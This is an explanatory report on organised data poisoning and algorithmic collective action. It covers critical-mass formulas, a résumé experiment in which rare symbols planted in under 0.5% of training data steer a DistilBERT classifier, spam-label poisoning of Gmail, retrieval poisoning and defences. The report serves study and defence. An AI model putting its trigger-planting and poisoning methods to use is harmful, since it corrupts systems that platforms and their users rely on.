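# Organised data poisoning by users and creators: how groups alter the data that recommendation, classification and generative systems learn from

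## How users' data reaches a model, and what counts as organised manipulation

Organised data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning system's training data by a group following an agreed plan. Such groups include fans who want a musician to reach more listeners, artists who object to software that imitates their style, and forum members angry at a company's use of their posts. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so the people who supply the examples have some influence over that behaviour, though each person has very little. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about music streaming, where altering one playlist barely matters and the effect comes from enough people pursuing the same goal.

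Researchers call such efforts algorithmic collective action. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, define it as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model's behaviour. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea from twentieth-century social science on free riding, or leaving others to do the work of a common cause, to later research on "data leverage", which treats users' data as a means of pressure on companies.

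### From the maker to the output

In three invented examples, a listener adds a little-known song to her running playlist, an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox on his own website, and a retired plumber answers a question on a home-repair forum about a leaking valve.

The playlist reaches a model most directly, because the streaming company already stores it. The drawing and the comment take a less direct route. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that developers of large generative models commonly scrape data from a wide range of public sources. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads whatever is at each address at the time. If the illustrator has replaced his fox since the list was made, the developer gets the replacement, unless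 the list's publisher also supplied a digital fingerprint of the original to check against.

The plumber's sixty words would be a tiny part of a large model's training text. Vassilev and colleagues cite one estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is trained on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Before training, developers remove some material. Filters against tampering rely on altered items looking different from ordinary ones. An early method tests each item and drops it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy; later methods need less computation. In a very large corpus, altered items may still be very difficult to find.

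Training then adjusts the parameters so that the model's errors on the remaining items shrink. What it learns from an item depends on the kind of model:

- A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. From items that carry labels, it learns where one category ends and the next begins. The fox, with the label "illustration", shifts the border between illustrations and photographs by a hair.
- A recommendation system learns which items go together, and for whom. The listener's edit is a small piece of evidence that the unknown song belongs with the others on her list, and the system may later suggest it to a stranger with similar taste.
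- A generative model learns to produce new content that resembles its training data. A language model does this by predicting the next token, so the plumber's answer makes certain words slightly more likely to follow "leaking valve". An image model can learn from the drawing what foxes look like and, with enough of the illustrator's work, how he draws them.

Language models usually go through further rounds of training on much smaller datasets, such as example answers and human judgements of which of two replies is better. Developers sometimes recruit large numbers of people to produce this data, which gives contributors a second way to influence the model, and each contribution has more effect here.

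How often a system learns from new data also matters. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over part of the training process. The documented cases they list involve systems that kept learning from new data after release: Gmail's spam filter, a malware-detection service, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and took down after less than 24 hours of contact with users. If a model is trained only once a year, a group has to wait for the next training run and may never find out whether its items were in the data.

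### Training data, retrieved pages and inputs

Outsiders can influence a model's answers without changing its training data. When a user asks a question, many chatbots fetch documents or web pages and give their text to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the members of the repair forum agree to write that a local cat invented the ball valve. A chatbot that finds the thread may repeat the story at once, and the story can disappear from its answers once the moderators delete the thread. Retrieval poisoning is a fair name for this, although the trained model itself does not change.

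The remaining place where users' data reaches a model is the input to a finished model. Someone who words a question to get round a chatbot's restrictions, or alters a photograph so that a classifier misreads it, affects the answer to that input but leaves the model unchanged for the next user.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these by whether the attacker controls the training data, the resources a system consults while running, or the queries. They reserve "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage. The same item can fall into more than one of these categories. A developer can scrape the plumber's comment for training, and a chatbot can retrieve it to answer a question. A playlist is training data for everyone's recommendations and also the input the system uses to pick songs for the playlist's owner. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) addresses this overlap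 and finds that a collective can influence a model through training even without controlling the inputs the model later receives.

The press uses "poisoning" more loosely. MIT Technology Review's article *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* covered people who delete their accounts and people who upload their photographs to a rival service, although neither group adds bad examples to any training set. A headline about "poisoned" AI could refer to training data, retrieved pages, inputs or none of these, and each meaning would require different evidence.

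### What data poisoning is, and what it aims at

Data poisoning here means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves differently. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, use a narrower definition: inaccurate or harmful data that makes a model perform poorly. That definition fits protesters but not fans, who want a recommender to suggest one song more often and have no wish to ruin it. Some researchers would object to calling the fans' behaviour poisoning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* stresses that its participants use playlists authentically and hardly disturb anyone else's recommendations, in contrast to attacks that use artificial data. This difference affects whether a campaign is defensible, but in both cases people choose their data based on what they expect a model to learn from it.

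Security researchers usually sort poisoning by its aim. One aim is general damage, or "availability" poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. The simplest method of general damage is to mislabel training items, but this may require mislabelling a large share of the data, and the operator can usually notice because overall accuracy drops.

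A targeted attack tries to cause errors on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Overall accuracy changes little, so the attack is hard to notice and defences against it are weak. Shilling, the use of fake ratings or profiles to push a product up a recommender's list, is selective in the same way.

The last aim is a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a category of their choice. Afterwards the classifier put any image with the patch into that category. A backdoor therefore requires someone to mark the training items and later the input. This is a burden for a lone attacker but can be quite natural for a collective whose members keep producing their own playlists or posts, and much of the mathematical work on collectives starts from a shared mark of this kind.

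Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which carefully optimised poison changed a classifier's performance while making up less than 1% of the training set in one case and 3% in another. Those figures are a poor guide to cruder methods, such as a thousand people playing music they dislike. For these, Vincent and colleagues consider a scenario in which a majority of users take part. That would make the data close to worthless, but no organiser should count on so many people joining.

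### Data leverage: withholding, altering, giving elsewhere

Altering data is one of several options for a group that wants something from a technology company. Vincent and colleagues define data leverage as the power that comes from computing systems depending on people's data, and describe three "levers". In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they contribute harmful data. In conscious data contribution, they give good data to a competitor. The levers can overlap, because poisoning becomes a data strike if the company detects the poisoned data and deletes it.

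In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender with 1 million ratings by 6,040 people. They removed the data of randomly chosen users, retrained the system and measured the share of people's highly rated films that still came out at the top of their lists. The share was 77.4% with everyone's data and 76.7% with 30% of users on strike. An unpersonalised list, which ranks films by average rating, scores only 1.4 percentage points below the full system, so the strike removed 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation. MIT Technology Review reported this as a 50% cut in the system's accuracy, which on this measure fell by 0.7 percentage points.

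A larger dataset partly protects a system from strikes. In a dataset with twenty times as many ratings, a strike by 30% of users removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalisation. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who got generic lists. Users who had not joined lost 4.2%, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. Strikes by similar people had a greater effect on others like them. When half of the women in the smaller dataset struck, the score fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else who had stayed.

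In simulations, contributing data to a rival looks more effective than a data strike. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a data-rich company and a small competitor on two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. Data from 20% of users took the competitor at least 80% of the way to the best achievable performance on all four. Early examples improve a model far more than later ones, so a small strike does little harm to a company with plenty of data, while a small contribution can greatly help a company with almost none. A better model does not guarantee that the competitor survives, since it still needs capital and customers. In both sets of simulations, every participant also did as planned, which does not happen in real groups.

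### Which cases count

This report covers cases in which several people follow an agreed plan to change data in order to change how a system behaves. Changing data includes adding and withdrawing it.

Manipulation counts as organised when people knowingly follow a shared instruction, even without a leader or an elaborate plan. *Applications of algorithmic collective action*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a collective that pools its members' data and tells each member how to modify their own. But Battiloro and colleagues note that real collectives have tended to be decentralised and fragmented, and Vincent and colleagues think a hashtag may be enough to start a large campaign.

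Three invented cases fall outside organised manipulation. A hacker breaks into a hospital's server and swaps the labels on 4,000 X-rays. This is data poisoning, and the results could be terrible, but he acts alone. A shoe company fills running websites with advertisements, and a language model is later trained on them. The company had a plan and plenty of staff, but it was trying to sell shoes to readers, and the effect on the model was a by-product. A clerk accidentally pastes a column one row too low and ruins a training set.

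Other cases are harder to classify. A seller with two hundred fake accounts fails the first test because the seller is one person, although the recommender receives two hundred profiles that are hard to distinguish from those of a fan club. Research on this kind of shilling is still useful because groups can use the same mechanism. Ten thousand people who discover a song in the same week because a film used it pass the first test but fail the second, though their data may look much like a campaign's. Tay is doubtful for a similar reason, since many users fed it material but their number alone does not establish that they had agreed to act together.

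### The evidence ladder

Meeting the tests shows only that a group attempted manipulation. Five questions, which form an evidence ladder, help to settle whether the attempt worked. The table applies these questions to a fan campaign to promote a song.

| Question | What would justify a yes |
|---|---|
| Did the group alter data? | Members' playlists contain the song because of the plan |
| Did the operator collect the altered data? | The platform stored the edits and did not discard them |
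| Did training or retrieval use it? | The operator confirms it, or researchers trained the model themselves |
| Did outputs change? | The system recommends the song more often than it would have without the campaign |
| Did the group reach its aim? | The musician gains listeners |

These questions apply to every case in the following sections, and the answers are often unknown. The middle questions are the hardest to answer because outsiders can count posts and playlists but cannot inspect a company's training set. Nicholas Vincent, who worked on all three data-leverage papers, told MIT Technology Review that only the company really knows how far a campaign has affected its system. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers train the model themselves and can compare its outputs with and without the altered data. Their positive answers to the third and fourth questions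 apply to that model, but a commercial system with its own filters and far more data may respond differently.

A group can also reach its aim without affecting a model. In January 2021 millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts and moved to Signal or Telegram, after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. MIT Technology Review describes this as a possible early example of data leverage. Users did withdraw data, and Facebook at least delayed the change. But the loss of millions of customers would explain the delay even if none of Facebook's models had got worse, so the answer to the fourth question remains "unknown".

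## How a small group can change a classifier

On a job site for freelancers, a classifier may read each profile and tag it with skills, so that clients looking for a web developer see profiles tagged "web development". Suppose some freelancers want more people to get this tag. They agree on a mark, an unusual dash that readers will hardly notice, add it to their profiles and list web development as their skill. If the classifier learns to associate the dash with the tag, anyone who adds the dash later will get the tag too.

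In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculated how many people such a plan needs. Earlier research on strategic classification had examined how a firm can anticipate individuals who adapt to its rules, whereas they examined how a group can anticipate the way a firm learns. They found that a very small group can be enough if its mark is rare.

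### The mixture model

In the model, each person supplies one item with features x, such as the text of a profile, and a label y, such as a skill. The base distribution, P0, gives the frequency of every combination of features and label when nobody organises. A fraction α of the people form the collective and alter their items according to a shared plan, and P* is the distribution of the altered items. The firm trains on the mixture P:

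P = αP* + (1 − α)P0

If 200 of 100,000 freelancers take part, α is 0.002, so 0.2% of the firm's data comes from P* and 99.8% from P0.

Each member adds the mark and changes the label to a target label, y*. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier assigns y* to a randomly chosen person's item after that person adds the mark. Critical mass is the smallest α at which some plan reaches a chosen level of success, such as 90%.

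Besides α, success depends on how rare the mark is, which labels already go with it, and how good the classifier is:

- The uniqueness of the signal, ξ, is an upper limit on the share of base items that look like marked ones anyway. If ten in 100,000 freelancers already use the dash, ξ is 0.0001.
- The suboptimality gap, Δ, is the largest lead that any label has over y* among such items in the base distribution. If 60% of the people with a certain marked profile are database administrators and 40% are web developers, the gap for that profile is 0.2. Δ is the largest gap over all possible marked profiles, and it cannot exceed 1.
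- The classifier's suboptimality, ε, measures how far its choices are from always picking the most probable label. It is the amount of probability that one would have to move between labels to make the classifier's choices the most probable ones. An optimal classifier has an ε of 0, and no classifier needs a value above 0.5.

Theorem 1 of Hardt and colleagues combines these into a guaranteed minimum of success:

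S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) · ξ

This is the corrected form from August 2024. Etienne Gauthier, a researcher at Inria in Paris, pointed out a mistake in the earlier analysis of ε.

### Why the theorem holds

For each kind of item, an optimal classifier picks the label that occurs most often with it in the training data. The 200 members' marked profiles all have the label "web developer". Among the other 99,800 freelancers, about ten happen to use the same dash, and in the worst case all ten have some other skill, which makes Δ equal to 1. Each of those ten profiles can cancel out at most one member's profile. The group therefore loses the effect of at most about ten of its 200 profiles, or 5%, and the classifier gives the tag to at least 95% of marked profiles.

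The formula gives the same result. With ε = 0, Δ = 1, ξ = 0.0001 and α = 0.002, the fraction (1 − α)/α is 499. Multiplying it by 0.0001 gives 0.0499, so success is at least 95.01%.

Solving the formula for α gives an upper limit on the critical mass. Let K be the middle factor, ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε), and S* the chosen level of success:

α* ≤ Kξ / (1 − S* + Kξ)

For 90% success against an optimal classifier, with Δ = 1, members have to outnumber the other people with the mark by ten to one. When ξ is 0.0001, this takes 0.1% of the data, or 100 of the 100,000 freelancers. If the group picks a more common mark, with ξ at 0.01, it needs 9.1%, or about 9,100 freelancers against roughly 900 others. A smaller group might also succeed, since the formula gives only a size that guarantees that success rate.

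The other two quantities matter less unless they are extreme. If Δ is 0.2 instead of 1, the group with the common mark needs about 2% of the data instead of 9.1%. But long texts are nearly all unique, and a unique text appears with only one label, so 1 is the safe value to assume. When Δ is 1, K simplifies to 1/(1 − 2ε). An ε of 0.1 then raises the critical mass for the rare mark from 0.1% to about 0.125%, and an ε of 0.4 raises it to 0.5%. At an ε of 0.5, there is no guarantee.

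A group can therefore steer a good classifier more easily than a bad one, because a good classifier learns whatever regularities the data contain, including the dash, which a bad one may miss.

The guarantee generously assumes that every member carries out the plan correctly. It also assumes that members are a random sample of everyone on the site, because the model obtains P* by applying the plan to items drawn from P0. In real groups, people choose whether to join. If all 200 members are graphic designers, the classifier may learn to respond to the dash on designers' profiles but still ignore it on accountants' profiles. The model also assumes a single collective, whereas Battiloro and colleagues derive guarantees for several acting at once.

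### When members cannot change labels

Members can often add a mark freely but have no control over the label, which a client or the platform's staff may assign. Hardt and colleagues therefore analysed a plan in which only members whose items already have the target label add the mark, and the others leave theirs unchanged.

This plan needs enough people with the right label among every kind of person. The model expresses this as a number p: whatever a person's features, the probability that they have the label y* is at least p. Against an optimal classifier, the critical mass is then at most

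(1 − p)ξ / ((1 − S*)p)

With the rare mark and a target of 90% success, the critical mass is 0.9% if p is 0.1, compared with 0.1% when members can change labels. The 0.9% amounts to 900 freelancers, of whom only about 90 need to have the right label and add the dash. If p is 0.01, the critical mass rises to 9.9%. In practice p may be close to zero, because some profiles are very unlikely to belong to a web developer. A group can leave out a small share of unusual profiles and accept that it may not succeed on them.

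The people who add the mark under this plan gain little from doing so because they already have the tag. The benefit goes to whoever uses the mark later.

### Erasing a signal and steering the parameters

A group may instead want the classifier to ignore some feature, a goal Hardt and colleagues call erasing a signal. Video creators, for example, might want a video's length not to affect its quality rating. Members leave their videos unchanged but give each one the most common label among videos that match it in everything but length. Success is the probability that the classifier gives a video the same label with and without the information on length.

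The critical mass depends on a quantity τ: the largest difference that knowing the length makes to the probability of any label, averaged over all items. It is at most

(2τ + ε/(1 − ε)) / (1 − S* + 2τ)

If τ is only 0.01, a group needs up to 16.7% of the data for 90% success against an optimal classifier. With an ε of 0.05, the share needed rises to about 60%. Erasing also requires members to know which labels are common for which items, so they have to pool their data to estimate this. Planting a rare mark doesn't require such a large share of the data or any knowledge of which labels are common.

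Hardt and colleagues also analysed firms that fit a model's parameters by minimising its average error. In the simplest case, the error is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the parameters. Each item pulls the parameters towards values that reduce its own error, and training ends where these pulls balance. The group chooses the model it wants and submits items that cancel everyone else's pull at that point. If members' items pull nine times as hard there as other people's, 10% of the data is enough. The group has less pull to overcome when the model it wants already fits the base data well.

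A neural network's error is not bowl-shaped, so the group has to observe the model at every training step and respond with new data. There must also be a path to the desired model along which the base data alone would change the model only slightly at each step. Users can have this kind of access in federated learning, where their own devices compute parts of the training, but freelancers who upload a profile once do not.

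### The résumé experiment

Theorem 1 assumes that the firm knows the mixture P exactly. A real firm has only a limited sample, which contains no copy of a stranger's résumé with the dash added. The classifier therefore has to apply to the stranger's résumé what it learned about the dash from the members' résumés, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

To test this, Hardt and colleagues trained a language model called DistilBERT to assign up to ten software and IT skills to each résumé from a large platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 résumés for training and the remaining 4,783 for testing. The dataset's makers had taken the skill labels from the opening of each résumé, so the researchers deleted the first 20 words to stop the model from reading off the answer. After five passes through the training data, about 97% of the model's decisions on individual labels were correct.

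They then simulated campaigns in more than 2,000 training runs. In each run they picked résumés at random and, after every 20 words, inserted a small dash-like symbol that no other résumé contained. After training the model, they put the same symbol into every test résumé and counted how often the model assigned the target skill and how often it ranked that skill first.

| Target skill | Share of résumés with it | Threshold when members change text and label | Threshold when members change text only |
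|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | under 0.5% of the data | about 1% |
| Web developer | 23% | under 0.5% | about 2% |
| Software developer | 50% | under 0.5% | about 5% |

When the group also changed labels, fewer than 125 altered résumés were enough to control the model's output consistently. Without label changes, the group had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or roughly 275 for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. The figure of "a few hundred resumes" in the paper's introduction is too low for software developers.

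The text-only plan also had a weaker effect. It made the model include the target skill among its tags, but not reliably as its first choice. Hardt and colleagues suspected that p was small, since many résumés gave strong evidence for some other skill. To test this, they replaced the labels of 10%, 20% or 30% of the training résumés with random ones, so that every kind of résumé sometimes had the target label. Even small amounts of randomisation made the plan much more successful at controlling the first choice. A group that can't change labels can therefore succeed more easily on a platform whose labels are already unreliable.

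Two further results agree with the theory. Both plans worked less well when the researchers stopped training after fewer passes, which left the model further from optimal. Varying the symbol's spacing between every 10 and every 50 words made hardly any difference, as expected if only its rarity matters.

The experiment is good evidence that a few marked examples can change a model of this kind. But it was a simulation on an existing dataset, and no freelancers took part. It assumed that everyone would remember to add the dash and that the firm would not check for odd symbols. DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with current language models. The researchers measured tags, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have got more work.

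*Crowding Out The Noise*, a later paper by a different team, repeats part of the experiment with the same résumés, small model and symbol, and again has members change both text and label. It finds the planted association again and extends the test to images and bank records. The repeated result makes an error in the original code less likely, but does not show how a newer or much larger model would respond.

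### The choice of learning algorithm

Real classifiers rarely behave like the optimal one in Theorem 1. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, studied two common ways of training and found that a group's success and effective size depend heavily on the method, so a group with 1% of the data may have the influence of a larger or smaller one.

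One of the methods, distributionally robust optimisation, aims to lower the error on whichever part of the data the model handles worst, rather than the average error. Firms may use it to treat minorities more fairly. It could also help a small collective, because the model gets the members' strange items wrong at first and so gives them extra weight. As the group grows, the model gets more of these items right and the extra weight may disappear. This would fit a finding from the same work, reported on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning* page, that success does not always rise with group size when fair learning algorithms are used.

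If so, critical mass is a less useful number than it seems, because a group that has just passed it might recruit another thousand people and end up with less influence.

The other method, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train neural networks. It updates the parameters after each small batch of items and tends to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. A single symbol that always appears with one label is a very simple pattern, so this tendency ought to help a group that plants one. The Max Planck page reports that collectives can take advantage of such biases. But the group would have to know or guess how the firm trains its model, and firms seldom publish this.

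### What a group can find out in advance

The formulas above contain quantities that no group of users knows, such as how common its mark is on the whole platform. Members may also be penalised for altering their data, so they have reason to estimate the effect before they start. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, developed a way to do this using the members' own unaltered data. The group must also know the total number of people on the platform and assume a value for the classifier's suboptimality.

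Members pool their data and count how often each kind of marked item occurs with each label. They then subtract a margin of error from the expected success. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of members, so a group a hundred times larger has a margin ten times smaller.

The guarantee rises in steps as the group grows, because each kind of marked item switches to the target label all at once when the group reaches a certain size. That size depends on how often members submit that kind of item and how strongly the rest of the population links it to another label. With many kinds, the steps blend into a smooth curve like those in the résumé experiment.

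The number of members matters as well as their share of the data, because a larger group's estimates have a smaller margin of error. One per cent of a huge platform's users can therefore estimate more precisely than 1% of a small one's. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data about product evaluations and concluded that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collectives.

But the margins are severe for groups with a small share of the data. In the easiest case for their main formula, all marked items look alike, nobody used the mark before, there are two labels, and the classifier is optimal. Even then, for a guarantee at 95% confidence, a group with 10% of the data needs about 1,700 members, and a group with 0.2% needs about 2.8 million. The smaller-share group may well succeed without that guarantee, since its success is at least 95% under Theorem 1 if ξ is 0.0001.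 The numbers are this high partly because the margins rest on an inequality that Gauthier and colleagues chose for simplicity and describe as loose for rare events. A sharper inequality would lower them.

They also improved the text-only plan by having members with the wrong label make their items look as little like marked ones as possible, so that those items don't work against the group.

### Training with differential privacy

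A firm that protects its users' privacy may also make its classifier harder to steer. One form of protection, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result of training. If two datasets differ in a single record, the probability that training on one of them produces a given result may be at most e^b times the probability with the other, plus a very small allowance. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. The factor e^b is about 2.7 for a budget of 1 and more than three million for a budget of 15.

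In the usual method, the firm calculates at each training step how each item would shift the parameters, limits each shift to a maximum size, and adds random noise to the total. The limit weakens the members' combined push, and the noise randomly changes its direction. The method has a limited effect on a large group because its guarantee is meant for individuals. For a group of k people, the privacy budget is in effect k times as large.

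*Crowding Out The Noise* derives a lower bound on a group's success that falls in proportion to the noise and rises with the group's size. Its experiments on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs of objects and bank customer records agree with this. In all four, a group needed a larger share of the data to reach near-perfect success as the budget fell from 15 to 1. The paper plots these shares but does not list their values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

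Privacy also costs the firm accuracy. These are the test results for the paper's main setting:

| Data | No privacy | Budget of 15 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The paper concludes that firms cannot use privacy to block collectives without making their own models uncompetitive. This is convincing for photographs but much less so for bank customers, where the strictest privacy setting lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The résumé figures are hard to interpret because they count each of the ten possible skills separately. A model that assigned no skills would still score 80% on a résumé with two, so 86% may not be a good result.

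A bank that adopted strict privacy protections could therefore make collective action by its customers harder, with almost no downside for itself, whether or not it meant to. *Crowding Out The Noise* reports no specific evidence that any firm has used privacy to protect itself from collective action.

### Spam reports and Gmail's filter

Gmail's spam filter is a classifier, and its users supply some of the labels. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In terms of the mixture model, the spammers changed the labels (y) and did not have to change the emails (x).

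*The War Against Spam*, an earlier paper by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007), explains why such reports might work. In the system it describes, clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" helped to determine each sender's reputation and to train the filter's rules. Mail from senders with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. People corrected only the filter's mistakes, and many rarely opened that folder.

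This could give spammers influence far out of proportion to their numbers. If a message about miracle pills is already in the spam folder, honest users have no reason to label it, and the only people who do may be the ones who sent it. A negligible share of Gmail's users could then supply close to 100% of the labels on that message. Taylor and colleagues also mention that spammers created thousands of accounts automatically.

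Bursztein recommends defences that would reduce this weight. A firm can cap the number of examples that each user contributes, or give less weight to each additional report from the same person. It can also compare the new and old classifiers on the same mail for suspicious differences, or require the new one to pass a test on a fixed set of known messages before release.

On the evidence ladder, the case gets no further than the second question:

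| Question | Answer for the Gmail reports |
|---|---|
| Did the group alter data? | Yes, by Google's account: spammers submitted false labels in bulk |
| Did the operator collect the altered data? | Yes: Google's staff observed the reports |
| Did training or retrieval use it? | Unknown: the filter learned from such reports in general, but Google may have discarded these |
| Did outputs change? | Unknown: Bursztein describes attempts and gives no effect on the filter |
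| Did the group reach its aim? | Unknown: he does not report whether more spam reached inboxes |

This description comes from the company under attack, which has little reason to publicise spammers' successes. It also does not show how many people sent the reports, and a few spammers with thousands of accounts would not count as a collective.

Firmer evidence that poisoning can break a spam filter comes from a laboratory. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Bursztein recommends testing old and new classifiers side by side, which would show whether the false reports to Gmail changed anything, but he gives no results from such a test.

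## How groups coordinate, and what happens when they err or conflict

An organiser cannot count on the perfect execution and lack of rivals that the basic formulas for critical mass assume. Somebody has to find 200 freelancers willing to use the unusual dash and give them an instruction they all understand the same way and follow correctly. Members also need a reason to take part, since people who leave the work to others can still benefit from the dash later.

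The economist Mancur Olson thought this last difficulty often leads to "collective inaction", in which people with a shared interest fail to act on it. According to an account of fan campaigns in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), he held that groups need incentives, an organisational structure or leadership to overcome it. But later research, summarised in *Crowding Out The Noise*, found that communities can manage shared resources successfully. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that smaller groups of similar people do this better. Large fan groups don't fit that description. Their members use different devices and follow detailed instructions, which are easy to misread.

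### Free riding and the #DeclineNow campaign

In 2019, couriers for DoorDash, a US food-delivery company, faced the problem of getting enough people to participate. Two of them, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the platform offered it to another for slightly more money. That October they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to reject any delivery that paid less than $7. DoorDash's minimum was $3 when BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported on the campaign. According to that report, a few people declining low-paid jobs made a significant difference in a market as small as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members (Bloomberg Law, *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm to Increase Pay*, 2021).

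When a courier declines an order, the higher price goes to the next driver. The courier who declined may wait unpaid for a better order, while one who ignores the campaign can accept the improved offer. The group countered this temptation. Members took pride in low acceptance rates, and moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, according to the parts of Bloomberg's report quoted in Slashdot's *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm To Increase Pay*. Levy turned down about 99% of his offers. DoorDash encouraged drivers to accept more orders by giving "Top Dasher" status to those who accepted at least 70%.

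Members say the campaign raised their pay, but the evidence is thin. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes an informal comparison that a courier, Amy Lee, published on her blog. Over about nine hours, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and drivers who chose selectively earned $21.15. This is a good argument for being selective, but it doesn't show that collective refusal raised DoorDash's offers, because a driver who takes only the best orders will earn more per hour even if the offers never change. A better test would compare offers in places or weeks with many decliners and with few, but Vice reports no such test.

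It is also unclear whether any DoorDash model learned from the refusals. The drivers were trying to trigger price increases in a system already in use, so the campaign is better evidence about participation than about poisoning.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) presents a mathematical model of declining low-paid orders. In the model, declining becomes less effective as the surplus of drivers grows. This is plausible, because when many drivers are idle, one of them will probably accept a $4 order. Past a certain surplus, participants' earnings also fall faster than those of non-participants. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers organise in shifts to reduce the surplus. If the model is right, a platform could weaken such a campaign by signing up more drivers. These results come from a model and do not establish what the couriers in the Lehigh Valley gained or lost.

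### Members who make mistakes

A member who joins and gets the instruction wrong can do more damage than one who stays at home. *Sync or Sink* analyses this by splitting the collective in two. A share α₁ of all the people on the platform follow the plan correctly, and a share α₂ try to follow it but make mistakes. Against an optimal classifier, when members can change both features and labels, success is at least

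1 − (α₂/α₁) · q · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) · ξ · Δ

The last term is the familiar resistance from people outside the group. In the new term, q is the share of the erring members' items that look like correctly marked ones, and Δ₂ is the largest lead any other label has over the target among those items.

Suppose 40 of the 200 freelancers make a mistake. If they type an ordinary hyphen instead of the agreed dash, q is 0 and the guarantee falls only from 95% to 94%, as if the group had shrunk to 160 people. If they use the right dash but forget to change their labels, q is 1 and Δ₂ can also be 1. The guarantee then falls to 69%, because each of their profiles links the dash to some other skill and can cancel out a correct profile.

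Karan and colleagues then repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés and let up to half of the members make mistakes. Some inserted a wrong symbol, and others scattered the right symbol at random through the text. Wrong symbols did more harm than misplaced ones, but groups with at least 0.5% of the data coped fairly well with either mistake as long as the labels were correct.

Wrong labels were much worse. When erring members used a wrong symbol and also picked a label at random, the success of a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group half that size, with 45 correct résumés and 5 wrong ones, did better than the larger group with 60 correct and 40 wrong. An organiser with limited time may therefore do better to check members' work than to recruit more members.

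The formula doesn't fully explain this loss. The erring members used the wrong symbol, so q should have been close to 0 and their labels should hardly have mattered. The model probably treated the different symbols as similar, perhaps because they all appeared every 20 words.

In the experiment, each member who erred also made a separate random mistake. In a real campaign, one garbled post could lead a thousand people to make the same mistake. *Sync or Sink* leaves such shared errors to future research.

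### Two groups and one classifier

The formula for mistakes also applies to a rival group, since a competing label has the same effect on the classifier whether it comes from a confused member or from somebody with another plan. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) simulated such rivals in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*. They trained DistilBERT on the same résumés, had two groups insert symbols and change labels, and counted how often the model ranked each group's target first. In the worst case, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when another group was active.

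The outcome depended on the symbols and the targets:

| Symbols | Targets | Effect compared with acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Different, both already in a few résumés | Different | Helpful, especially for small groups |
| Different, neither in any résumé | Different | Harmful |
| The same | Different | Harmful to both |
| Different | The same | Little loss |

The harm in the second row is surprising because the groups had nothing in common. The cause appears to be the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. Karan and colleagues found that it treated the two unfamiliar symbols as identical, so the model received one symbol with two competing labels. A group acting alone benefits from choosing the rarest mark it can find, but if two groups do this, the model may be unable to tell their marks apart.

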